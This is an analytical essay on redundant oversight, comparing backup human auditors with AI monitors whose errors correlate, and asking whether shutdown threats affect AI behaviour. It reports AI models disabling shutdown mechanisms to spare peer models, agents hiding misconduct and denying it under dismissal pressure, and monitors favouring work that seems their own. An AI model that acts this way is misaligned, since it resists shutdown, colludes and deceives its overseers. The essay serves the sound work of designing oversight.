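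Assuming that looking always works understates the value of backups, since the main reason to have them is to catch bad orders that another overseer checked and missed. If each overseer who looks misses 20% of bad orders, independently of the others, the same reasoning shows that with at least two overseers, a bad order gets through with probability (k/(0.8v))^(n/(n−1)).

| Overseers | Nobody looks, if looking always detects | Bad orders missed, if looking detects 80% | The same, if everyone always looks |
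|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 6.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 17.7% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 15.9% | 20.5% | Almost none |

One backup is worth adding here because it reduces the misses from 20% to 6.3%. Adding more increases the misses again, and eight overseers miss slightly more than one would alone. These figures depend on k/v. If looking took less effort, the firm could add more overseers before they missed more than one would alone. The figures also assume that the overseers cannot coordinate. If the firm names one person who must look at each order, that person cannot leave it to the others.

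The threat of dismissal does not solve this problem if everyone is dismissed together. When the auditor with 18 to lose and 1 to gain from skimming works alone, he reads carefully if the chance of detection is at least 5.6%. If the firm instead hires two such auditors and dismisses both when it finds that neither read the invoices, a detection probability of 11.1%, twice what one auditor needed, still leaves a 25% chance each month that neither reads them. To reduce that chance to 4%, the firm needs a detection probability of 27.8%, five times what one auditor needed.

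The firm can avoid this by checking each auditor's work separately and dismissing only the one who skimmed. Each auditor then faces the original condition, but the firm has twice as much work to recheck. Adding a backup can therefore require the principal to monitor more. Ting's model of redundant agencies also treats effort as a choice, but in that model the principal can end the whole jurisdiction.

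Scott Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make nuclear facilities less secure. Guards may leave the watching to one another, as in the volunteer's dilemma, and managers who feel well protected may take more risks elsewhere. Each new guard is also another person who might help a thief. If each guard has a 1% chance of being disloyal, and one disloyal guard is enough to let the thief in, the risk is 9.6% with ten guards and 39.5% with fifty. Similarly, an AI overseer that can read a company's files and halt its payments is another system that an attacker could take over.

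An AI monitor cannot leave the work to another monitor if it runs the same computation on every order and has no information about the other. The bigger concern with such monitors is that they could miss the same problems.

### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly studied this question with large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. When two models in the first collection were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second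 collection, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by about 2 percentage points in one collection and 7 in the other. More accurate models also did so more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. The rankings were therefore far from independent, although not all of the agreement was error, since some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor candidates by anyone's standard.

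An overseer can share a blind spot with the agent it watches as well as with other overseers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this by having nine models judge the answers of 39 models. They needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reward accuracy, since two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. Their measure has the form

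(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agreement measure is zero for models that agree no more than expected from their accuracy, and one for models that agree completely. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the models' confidence.

The judges graded each answer as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. The similar models were often more accurate, which explains part of this correlation. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the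 smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

In a study of 130 models, the more capable a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of similarly capable models from other developers. This is worrying because people are likely to rely most on AI oversight when systems are too capable for people to check. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and the study could not establish what explained the rest.

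A model can also be lenient towards work that appears to be its own. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that AI monitors rated the same action more favourably when the context implied that they had taken it themselves. The bias was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions, the cases where a firm most needs the monitor to flag a problem.

### How much a panel of models is worth

These similarities reduce the value of a panel, and statisticians have a way to estimate by how much. If n judges have an average error correlation r, the panel contains about as much information as

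n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

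All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The judges disagreed on 68% of the items, so a person called in whenever they disagreed would have to review most of the items.

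People often disagree about the sentences in this test, and the models were not the newest. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on a clearer task, picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. With that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time will both be wrong nearly 5% of the time, against 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge therefore catches less than half of the first's errors. The hypothetical overseers that share half their misses have an error correlation of 0.44, so that example was, if anything, a little optimistic for these models.

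On another set of comparisons, from a safety dataset, the majority vote of the same three judges was right 68% of the time, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

Correlations between pairs of overseers do not determine how often all of them will fail together. Chen (2026) proves this for three or more models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, and the 20% example shows why. Suppose each of three overseers misses 20% of bad orders and each pair misses 4% together, so every pairwise correlation is zero. If the third overseer misses every bad order that the first two both miss, all three together miss 4%, and the third adds nothing. If no bad order gets past all three, that figure is 0%, and if their misses are fully independent, it is 0.8%. A firm that knows only the correlations cannot tell which case it is in.

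Chen therefore counted the problems that every model failed. All 67 models in the test, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlation between each pair of models predicted 2.3%. The true rate is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. No method of choosing among the models' answers can produce a correct answer to a problem that all of them got wrong.

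Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answer questions or grade text, and the amount of overlap may differ when models monitor an agent's actions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.90 among a group of other models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions and found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini. The two studies used different measures and probably different versions of the models, but the gap is large enough that a firm shouldn't assume two models will be good backups for each other on one task because they were on another.

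An overseer might also notice a problem and not report it. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments in 2026 in which AI models acted to spare other models from shutdown. The comparison it gives with a control is about a model's own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism 31% of the time on average when another model was present and 1% of the time when it was alone. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the main effect but not its size. It found no significant difference when the one at risk was a human employee facing dismissal, so the behaviour does not appear to be a special loyalty among AI systems. Even so, if several AI overseers are all reluctant to get an agent shut down, they may all stay quiet about the same order.

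### What makes a backup independent

Buying the second overseer from a different developer seems to help only a little. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Blanken and Lepore describe a similar case from the 1950s, when the US Air Force and Army built separate medium-range missiles that one general thought were "about as alike as the Ford and the Chevrolet".

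A weaker model can be a better backup than a second leading model because its errors overlap less with the first model's. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. At that correlation, a leading model that is wrong 8% of the time and a small one that is wrong 34% of the time are both wrong on about 3.6% of items, compared with nearly 5% for two leading models.

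An overseer that is wrong a third of the time will probably object to many good orders. If either model can stop an order, the firm may spend much of its time investigating false alarms. If the two vote with others, the weak judges can make the result worse. On the task where the three leading models reached 93.3% by majority vote, a mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%. The weaker model is more useful as a cheap filter that sends suspicious orders to a more reliable check.

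Using a different type of AI system does not guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper alternative to language models for grading answers. This judge was confidently wrong on 83 of the items that all the language models had also judged. On 82 of those, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these could be errors in the answer key, which would also make every judge look wrong at once. Even so, a firm using one system to check the other would have learned almost nothing from the check on those items.

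Giving the overseers different evidence may help more than changing the model. Two monitors that read the purchasing agent's log will see the same convincing invoice. If one compares payments with what arrived at the warehouse, a forger has to fake the delivery as well. *JuryProbe* (2026) takes a related approach to judging factual claims. Models on a panel that rely on their own knowledge can all accept the same false claim, so the method doesn't rely on their agreement alone. It identifies approvals with a high risk of shared error and sends them for a more resource-intensive check against evidence.

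A persuasive invoice cannot sway a check that involves no AI. A spending limit will block the purchase of a $24 million book however good the agent's reasons are. A backup needs to fail in different circumstances from a language model, and a spending limit does. But a fraudulent supplier who keeps each invoice just under the limit will get through every time.

People are the most flexible alternative. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the average error correlation among three AI forecasters at 0.77 and cites other research that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Kohli's test found the equivalent of 5.8 independent votes among human annotators and 2.18 among the nine models. That comparison somewhat favors the people, because the majority human view was the answer key and a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. The person must also form a view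 before seeing the AI system's verdict, or the two opinions may not be independent.

But a human backup brings back the problem of effort. Suppose a catch is worth five times the effort of looking at an order, as in the volunteer's dilemma with k/v = 0.2. An AI monitor has already read the order, and it misses only 8% of bad ones. If the order is bad, looking makes a difference only 8% of the time, so it is worth 0.08v to the person but takes effort equal to 0.2v. A person who cares only about whether someone catches the fraud will never look. The better the AI monitor is, the less reason the human backup has to pay attention, even though the firm hired a person to find the cases the monitor misses.

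The firm can change this by rewarding the person for bad orders they catch themselves and by planting fake ones. The planted orders give the person something to find and help the firm check whether they are looking. Airport security agencies similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags.

By planting bad orders, the firm can also measure how independent the overseers are, counting how many orders get past all of them. Joint misses are rare, however, so the test needs many orders. To be 95% confident that three overseers together miss less than 0.8% of bad orders, the firm would need to plant about 370, with none getting past all three. The planted orders would also have to resemble the frauds that criminals will attempt. If the firm's own staff design them, the test may leave out the same tricks that the overseers do not know about.

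## When ending a mandate makes a backup unnecessary

A firm has to pay a backup overseer, and having a backup may lead the first overseer to relax. It would be cheaper to get careful work from one overseer, and the right to dismiss that person might be enough to do so. Ting reached a similar conclusion about government agencies, using a model in which a duplicate agency sometimes helps and sometimes makes things worse.

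### Ting's model of duplicate agencies

In the model, a political principal, such as a legislature, chooses how many agents will handle a task. The agents choose a policy or a level of effort, and their goals may be quite different from the principal's. Earlier work on redundancy took each agent's actions as given, which left out competition between agents and the temptation to let another agent do the work.

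Ting finds that a duplicate can help a principal whose agents do not share her goals. It helps less if even one agent roughly shares them. Several agents can achieve less than one because each may leave the work to the others. The principal may not need a duplicate if she can terminate the agent's jurisdiction, which is its authority over the task.

A small example, which is not Ting's 2003 model, shows how these results can all arise together. Its basic set-up comes from Ting (2002), *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, a paper on when a legislature should give several tasks to the same agency. In that paper, an agency chooses how likely a task is to succeed, the legislature cannot see the choice, and each further improvement is harder for the agency than the last.

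Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal and w to the agent, and that the agent must put in x²/2 of effort to succeed with probability x. Working alone, the agent gets a net payoff of wx − x²/2, which is largest when x = w. If the agent values success a fifth as much as the principal does, it therefore succeeds 20% of the time.

Suppose two such agents work separately and the task succeeds if either does. One agent's effort matters only if the other fails, so each chooses x = w(1 − x), which gives x = w/(1 + w). The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 1/(1 + w)².

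| Value of success to each agent (principal = 1) | One agent succeeds | At least one of two succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 30.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55.6% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% |

The duplicate helps when the agents care little about the task and hurts when w exceeds about 0.62. If one agent has a w of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the task succeeds 77.3% of the time, so the principal would do slightly better using only the more committed agent.

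Suppose next that both agents have a w of 0.2, but the principal ends the jurisdiction after a failure. Keeping it is worth 0.6 to an agent, so success is worth 0.8 in total. Under this threat, a single agent succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 30.6% for two agents who don't face it. Adding a second agent under the threat lowers the success rate to 69.1%, because each agent can keep the jurisdiction if the other succeeds.

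The threat has to outweigh the agent's aversion to the task. An agent who values the task's failure at 0.6 would do nothing in this example, and the principal would have to find someone else. A hard-working agent still fails 20% of the time through bad luck, and the principal has to end his jurisdiction in those cases too.

A legislature may have few other punishments available. In the 2002 paper, Ting rules out fines because the agency's only money comes from the legislature. He also notes that no court can enforce a politician's promise of future rewards. His main result suggests another way to get more out of one agent. If the agency wants to do less than the legislature would like, the legislature should tend to give it both tasks and pay disproportionately for success at both.

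Duplicate agents are overseers only if their task is to watch someone, so for the firm, the result about termination concerns its right to dismiss the auditor, not its right to switch off the purchasing agent. A legislature can also inspect a road it ordered, but a firm can't tell from a month without fraud reports whether the auditor caught a fraud, there was none, or he never looked.

### Idleness and honest mistakes

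Suppose an overseer earns $3,000 a month, and the effort of reading the month's orders is as bad for him as losing $2,000. Exactly one order a month is bad, and he takes enough pride in his work that seeing it caught is worth $1,000 to him. As before, he values a dollar next month at 90 cents today.

If the firm cannot dismiss him, he will not read the orders, because he would spend 2 to gain at most 1. Hiring more people like him, even ten, would not get the orders read. Free riding is not the reason, since each would refuse to read them even if he were the only one.

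Looking still costs him 1 more than it gives him, but if the firm can dismiss him, he has a job to protect. That job is worth 2 a month to him, or 20 in total, the same as the auditor's in the earlier example. He looks if the firm discovers at least 5.6% of his lapses. The firm could do this by planting a bad order in one month out of eighteen, chosen at random, and dismissing him if he lets it through.

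So far we have assumed that he catches every bad order he reads properly. Suppose instead that he misses 20% of them. The threat of dismissal won't reduce these misses this month, but an independent backup who also reads the orders, with the same miss rate, would cut them to 4%.

| Overseers | Bad orders missed, if looking always works | Bad orders missed, if looking fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
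| One, whom the firm cannot dismiss | 100% | 100% |
| Ten, whom the firm cannot dismiss | 100% | 100% |
| One, whom the firm can dismiss and tests often enough | 0% | 20% |
| Two, whom the firm can dismiss and tests often enough | 0% | 4% |

Dismissal therefore replaces a backup meant to make up for idleness, but not one meant to catch honest mistakes. An overseer who is unwilling to make the effort to check is useless as either kind of backup.

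Mistakes also make the threat less effective. When a planted order gets through, the firm can't tell whether the overseer failed to look or looked and was fooled. If it dismisses him either way, it has to plant an order in one month out of nine to make him look. With two such overseers, it has to plant one in about one month out of six, because each expects the other to catch most of what he would have caught. The same planted order can test both, provided they read it separately and the firm judges each by his own answer.

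Rare frauds create a similar problem. If a bad order turns up only once in ten months, reading the orders is mostly unrewarding, and the firm has to test even an infallible overseer in nearly one month out of five. An overseer is harder to motivate when there is little to find, although the firm may feel that it needs less testing then.

Whether the firm should pay for the backup depends on what a miss costs it. Blanken and Lepore give a rule for this. If each unit succeeds with probability p, independently of the other, and success is worth V, a second unit is worth its cost C when

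p(1 − p)V > C.

Suppose a firm faces one bad order a month, and an overseer who catches 80% of bad orders costs $3,000 a month. The overseer is worth hiring if the bad order would lose the firm more than $3,750. A second overseer, who would catch 80% of the bad orders the first missed, is worth hiring only if the loss would exceed $18,750. Between those amounts, a firm that can ensure the first overseer checks the orders has no reason to hire a second, even though the first will sometimes miss a bad one. The upper limit would be higher if the two overseers tended to miss the same orders.

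Dismissal could reduce honest mistakes over a longer period if the firm used it to find a better overseer, but that takes a lot of evidence. Suppose some overseers miss 20% of forgeries and others miss 40%, and the firm dismisses anyone who misses six or more of twenty forged orders planted as tests. It will wrongly dismiss about 20% of the better overseers and keep about 13% of the worse ones. With a test every nine months, twenty tests would take fifteen years. To finish in under two years, the firm would have to test roughly once a month, far more often than it needs to keep an overseer attentive.

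### Who checks the overseer

Whoever plants the bad orders may be idle too. If the owner hires a tester who plants nothing, the auditor will eventually notice that he never fails a test. The owner then needs to check the tester, and anyone hired to do that would need checking too.

Each level has much less work than the one before. If each person needs checking in one month out of nine, the person who checks the tester works in only one month out of 81. But every hired checker must value his job enough to fear losing it, and ensuring that can be expensive when he rarely works. The simplest solution is to end the chain early, with an owner who loses her own money when a fraud gets through. As in Jost's model, she may still skip the checks once she trusts the auditor, unless the checks are automatic.

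The tests also have to look like real orders. If the tester always invents a supplier with a foreign address, the auditor can read those orders and ignore the rest. He would pass every test, and the firm would have almost no chance of discovering a real lapse.

Some lapses come to light without any tests. A yearly stocktake may show that the firm paid for goods that never arrived. That is too late to stop the payment, but the threat of losing the job can still deter the auditor from skimming. A delayed loss weighs less in his decision, so the chance of detection has to be higher. In the simple case where looking always works, the required chance rises from 5.6% to 17.7% if a lapse takes a year to surface.

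Tests are harder to design when the principal does not know what good work looks like. Blanken and Lepore describe how the United States created the Lawrence Livermore laboratory as a rival to Los Alamos in the search for more advanced fusion weapons. When the Navy asked for a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, Los Alamos representatives said this was impossible. Edward Teller of Livermore promised one within five years, and the submarine *Ethan Allen* tested the missile in May 1962.

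Without Livermore, the Navy could not easily have known whether Los Alamos was describing the limits of physics or of its own efforts. It would not have found out by threatening to close Los Alamos. In such cases the principal may need a second agent to decide sensibly whether to terminate the first, so her right to terminate cannot be a reason to do without the second. A rival works best as a yardstick if it does the same work under similar conditions, whereas a backup meant to catch honest mistakes should work differently from the first agent.

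The agent himself may know that something has gone wrong, but the threat of termination can discourage him from saying so. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) studies an agent who receives a private signal of whether a project will succeed. Suppose a contractor discovers that his project has only a 10% chance of success. Finishing would cost the firm 20, and success would be worth 100, so the firm should cancel. But the contractor gets a bonus of 5 if the project succeeds. Keeping quiet is therefore worth 0.5 to him on average, and he will warn the firm only if it pays him at least that much.

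The firm can pay him 0.5 for the warning. But the payment makes failure a little more comfortable for him, so he has less reason to work hard at the start. Cancelling the project also weakens the connection between his early effort and the final outcome. Levitt and Snyder show that the principal can get the signal for free only if she doesn't use it in a way that affects the project. Where possible, she should commit to finishing some projects that she expects to lose money on.

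This is a serious drawback of relying on termination, because a principal who does little monitoring depends heavily on what her agent tells her. An auditor who notices that he approved a forged invoice last week is in much the same position as the contractor. If the firm dismisses auditors for every miss, he may say nothing and hope nobody finds the mistake, leaving the supplier free to send another forged invoice.

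### When the firm cannot afford to dismiss anyone

The threat also depends on what the firm would lose by carrying it out. Suppose the law requires the firm to have an auditor, and if he only skims the books, undetected fraud costs the firm 5 a month. Replacing him with a careful auditor would save 5 a month from next month on, which is worth 45 today. If finding and training the replacement costs 60, the firm is better off keeping him. He can work this out too, so testing him more often will not make him more careful.

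A second auditor who already knows the suppliers and the accounts might reduce the cost of replacing the first to 10. The firm would then gain 35 by dismissing an idle auditor, so its threat to do so would become believable. In this case the threat works because the firm has a backup, so it can't make the backup unnecessary.

Feinstein and Stein, in *Employee opportunism and redundancy in firms*, found a related benefit of duplication. Their main example is a research worker who learns about a project at work and leaves to develop it alone, when the firm cannot protect the idea with a patent. Leaving is worth less to him if a colleague may be working on the same project, because he may then have to compete with his old employer. They suggest that client relationships work similarly, since a client who also knows other partners is less likely to follow one partner out of the firm.

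Feinstein and Stein's model is about employees who quit, so applying it to dismissal extends it. In both cases, the employee has power over the firm because only he knows something it needs, and duplication removes that power. This benefit does not require two people to be equally careful or to make different mistakes. Feinstein and Stein deliberately leave out any gain in the chance of success from having two people on a project, but some duplication can still be worthwhile for the firm.

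A firm can make its threat of dismissal credible by dividing the invoices between two auditors, provided that either could take over the whole job. This costs much less than having both check every invoice, but a forged invoice gets no second check. It also protects the firm against only one idle auditor at a time. If both skim the invoices, the firm again faces a replacement cost of 60 or more, and they may realise that it cannot dismiss them together.

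Duplication is also common where one party has no right to dismiss the other. The US Marine Corps cannot end the Air Force's mandate. In 2012, Blanken and Lepore reported that the Corps had roughly 20 squadrons of its own attack aircraft. Marines felt that the other services had not given them enough air support in the Pacific during the Second World War or in Korea. The early Soviet army attached political commissars to officers of doubtful loyalty, and an order was valid only if a commissar had also signed it. This kept the officers under control but made it harder for them to run an efficient army.

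An extra overseer can burden the people he watches as well as the principal who pays him. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that overlap among regulators was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors in public-private partnerships in China. A principal who compares a backup's wages with the cost of replacing an agent may therefore underestimate the backup's total cost.

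### How governments end agencies

Legislatures have long had the power to end agencies, so their record gives some idea of how a shutdown right works in practice. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models a politician who has created an agency without knowing how often it will fail or defy her wishes. She learns mainly from scandals and disasters, because an agency's routine work rarely makes the news. She can end the agency, but doing so is expensive and practically irreversible.

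The best policy for her is to compare the agency's accumulated losses with what an average agency would have cost by the same age. She ends it when

Z(t) − kt > C + M,

where Z(t) is the total loss from the agency by age t, k is the average loss per year, C is the cost of termination, and M is an extra margin. The margin is there because she can always terminate later, but cannot undo a termination if the agency turns out to have been unlucky.

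For example, suppose an average agency costs her 1 a year, a scandal costs 4, and C + M is 7. An agency with a scandal every two years will have cost her 2 more than an average agency after its first scandal, and the excess will grow by 2 with each further scandal. It will reach 8 at the fourth, so she will end the agency after eight years. An agency with a scandal every four years costs no more than the average and survives. New agencies should be fairly safe at first because she has seen too little of them. The danger should rise as bad agencies accumulate scandals and fall once she has ended most of them.

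This differs from the older view that an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and grows steadily safer as it finds supporters. Carpenter and Lewis tested the two predictions on 398 American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory commissions and agencies meant to be temporary. By the end of 1997 the government had ended 227 of the 398, or 57%.

The risk of termination started low, rose and then fell. In the unadjusted data it was highest at about five years, although one statistical model could not distinguish the second year from the fifth. The paper's conclusion gives twelve years as the best estimate. The pattern is therefore better established than the date of the peak, but even five years would be very late for a principal who hoped to interrupt harm.

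The government was also less likely to close agencies when its deficit was large, even though politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. The model predicts this, because closing an agency costs money in the short run. The finding weakened when Carpenter and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies created that year, and it was no longer statistically significant in one of their three models. They also found that the risk of closure was over 60% higher when the same party held the presidency and Congress, which makes it easier to agree on a closure.

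The tasks of a closed agency often continue elsewhere. After the savings and loan crisis, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 and divided its regulatory duties among two new bodies and a restructured one. When Republicans tried to eliminate the Department of Energy in 1996, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programmes would have to continue anyway. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but her point is fair. A principal who still needs the task done has to pay for a substitute, which may be no better.

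Some closures had little to do with performance. Congress eliminated its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after Republicans who resented the office's expansion into new areas won a majority. Across the sample, agencies were more likely to be closed when control passed to a party that had not created them. An agency that expects to lose its mandate after the next election has less reason to perform well now. The threatened officials in Alexander and Holloway's model stop working for the same reason.

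This evidence cannot show whether the threat of closure makes agencies work harder, because Carpenter and Lewis assume that each agency has a fixed tendency to fail. They suggest adding strategic behaviour like that in Ting's model later, but defend the assumption partly by noting that an agency consists of many people. Each official may fear closure but expect his own effort to make almost no difference to whether it happens. A threat to close a 500-person audit department may therefore motivate each employee less than a threat to dismiss one auditor would motivate that auditor.

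### Conditions for doing without a backup

A firm can reasonably rely on its right to dismiss one overseer, and do without a backup, if all of the following are true:

- The overseer misses things mainly because he does not look. If he looks and is fooled, the firm needs better training, different evidence or a second opinion.
- He values the job enough to fear losing it.
- Someone other than the overseer discovers his lapses often enough, and he cannot tell the tests from the real work.
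- Careful work mostly protects him from dismissal.
- The firm can afford to replace him. It needs a substitute who costs less than putting up with the idle overseer, and who will not have the same faults.
- The firm can survive the misses that remain. With the figures used here, this means that a monthly bad order costs it less than about $18,750.

The last condition is the easiest for a firm to judge before it hires anyone. An agent that can transfer the firm's entire bank balance will not meet it, so the firm should pay for an independent second check on those transfers even if its auditor is diligent and easy to replace.

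## Whether the prospect of shutdown changes what an AI system does

The threat of dismissal makes a human auditor careful because he would lose his salary. An AI system that checks the same invoices earns no salary, so the firm's threat to shut it down for letting a forged invoice through will work only if something in the system functions as continuation value, the value of staying in operation.

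### What an AI system could lose

Training may have given the model a preference for continuing to run. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, and most of the people in it want to stay alive and keep their jobs. Or the system may give great weight to finishing its task. An agent halfway through a batch of payments cannot finish the batch if the firm halts the agent, so it would have a reason to keep running, but only until the batch is done.

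An AI system may also not find careful reading tedious, in which case it has no reason to skim and all its misses are honest mistakes. The threat of shutdown is useful only if the system would otherwise hold back some effort, and would hold back less to avoid being shut down.

A developer can also improve an AI system's conduct without threatening it. One way is to train the system by giving it thousands of invoices, scoring its verdicts and adjusting the model to make verdicts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Another is selection, which means building several versions, testing them and keeping the best. Both methods would work on a system that had no information about shutdown. A threat works only if it changes what the system does during the task, and researchers have tested whether it does.

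### Threats and tips in the prompt

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested the popular idea, repeated by Google co-founder Sergey Brin, that models do better when threatened. Five models answered 198 very hard science questions and 100 engineering questions, trying each question 25 times under each of nine prompts. One prompt was just the question. Others offered a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, or threatened to punch the model or report it to human resources. The one closest to dismissal was an email warning that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it got the question right in 100 out of 100 trials.

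No threat or offer had a meaningful overall effect. The shutdown email sharply lowered the scores of two Gemini models on the engineering questions, because they responded to the email and neglected the questions. The only notable improvement was nearly 10 percentage points, when one model read a story about a mother with cancer, a $1 billion reward and a predecessor killed for not checking their work. The story mixes a threat with a reward and a role to play, so it is impossible to tell which part helped.

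Scores on individual questions changed by as much as 36 points under some prompts, probably partly by chance. With 25 attempts at each question, 36 points is nine correct answers, and among hundreds of questions a few differences that large will occur even if the prompt has no effect.

This is fairly weak evidence about auditors. A hard physics question mostly tests what a model knows, so extra effort may not help. The email also set a nearly impossible standard. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of doing so 100 times in a row. Ferejohn's politician gives up when voters ask for too much. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

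*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested models of a similar age, but on tasks with more room for effort, such as writing, programming and summarising. Promises and threats made the models report more motivation. When choosing between two tasks, the models were also more likely to pick one that came with a payment or a punishment. But the effects on their work were mixed and varied from model to model. The prospect of losing money generally had more effect than the prospect of earning it, which is mildly encouraging for using dismissal as a threat. Telling a model that the task was pointless reliably made its work worse.

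If a firm asks its AI auditor whether the threat of shutdown motivates it, the auditor may say yes and still do no better work than it would without the threat.

### Preferences that do not act as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested newer models and directly examined the gap between their choices and their work. They first asked seven models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people from one country or 1,000 from another. The choices were consistent, and a ranking fitted to some of them predicted about 94% of the rest.

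The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked in its top third in one version and in its bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two entries without being told what was at stake in either.

| What the prompt added | Compared with | How often its entry won |
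|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model preferred | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" as a description of the model | "Skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models worked no better for outcomes they preferred, and a bigger gap between the outcomes made no difference. The plea had a large effect, so the judges could detect better work. Part of that effect may be due to length, since the plea made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to favour longer entries. But a separate model found that, with the plea, the essays had more depth and the failure reports had more concrete recommendations.

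In the effort condition, an AI auditor's continuation value counts only if it affects the auditor's work. Zhou and Ackerman found that a consistent preference may have no such effect, so an auditor that always chooses to keep running over being switched off might not work any differently when shutdown is possible. They did not offer the models their own survival, and they could not afford to test the most advanced models. The threat of shutdown could still affect a model's work even though the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not, but that would be surprising.

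An incentive may need to change the rules of a task to change behaviour. In four of the simulated tasks in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), the incentive in the prompt only restated a goal the agent already had, and it made almost no difference. The paper contrasts these with incentives built into the payoffs, such as an expected penalty in a bargaining task. Companies often tell their AI systems that they are graded on accuracy, which, on this evidence, probably achieves little.

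*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents had to make an audit judgment while someone pressed them to change it. In some cases, the pressure included a hint about the agent's career or future employment. The hint never made the agents yield more. Compared with a neutral message of the same length, it made them 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter and reduced how far they moved in the direction of the pressure by 5.8% of the possible distance.

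The agents evidently understood the hint, but they responded as auditing standards prescribe rather than as people with careers to protect might. Both hints also praised the agent, which may explain some of the result, since one of the neutral messages, which approved of the agent's paperwork, also reduced yielding.

### When a threat makes conduct worse

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) cites experiments from 2025 which found that some models would harm others when they faced shutdown, whereas most newer models comply with almost all ordinary requests to stop. The paper's own experiments suggest that threats can still backfire. An agent that managed a company's financial files and faced dismissal if the company kept losing money sometimes turned to misconduct and later denied it. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests whether an agent will do something unsafe when its functions, autonomy and resources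 are threatened.

The theory of dismissal predicts this danger for any agent that does value its position. Such an agent can avoid dismissal for bad results by working harder or by hiding them. Suppose careful work takes 1 unit of effort, while hiding a lapse takes 0.5 and always succeeds. The agent will then hide the lapse however much it has to lose, because a larger stake makes it keener to avoid dismissal but leaves hiding the easier way to do so. The firm has to make hiding harder, which requires someone other than the agent to check the results.

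### Shutdown tests from recorded work

The firm needs an AI agent to stop when told, whether or not the agent fears shutdown. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) test this in *ShutdownMod* using recordings of agents at work. They cut a recording off partway through, add a request to shut down, and give the result to the model they are testing, as though that model had done the work so far. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that shows whether the request came from the authorised operator. The signature matters because an agent should ignore a stop order that a stranger has planted in a file.

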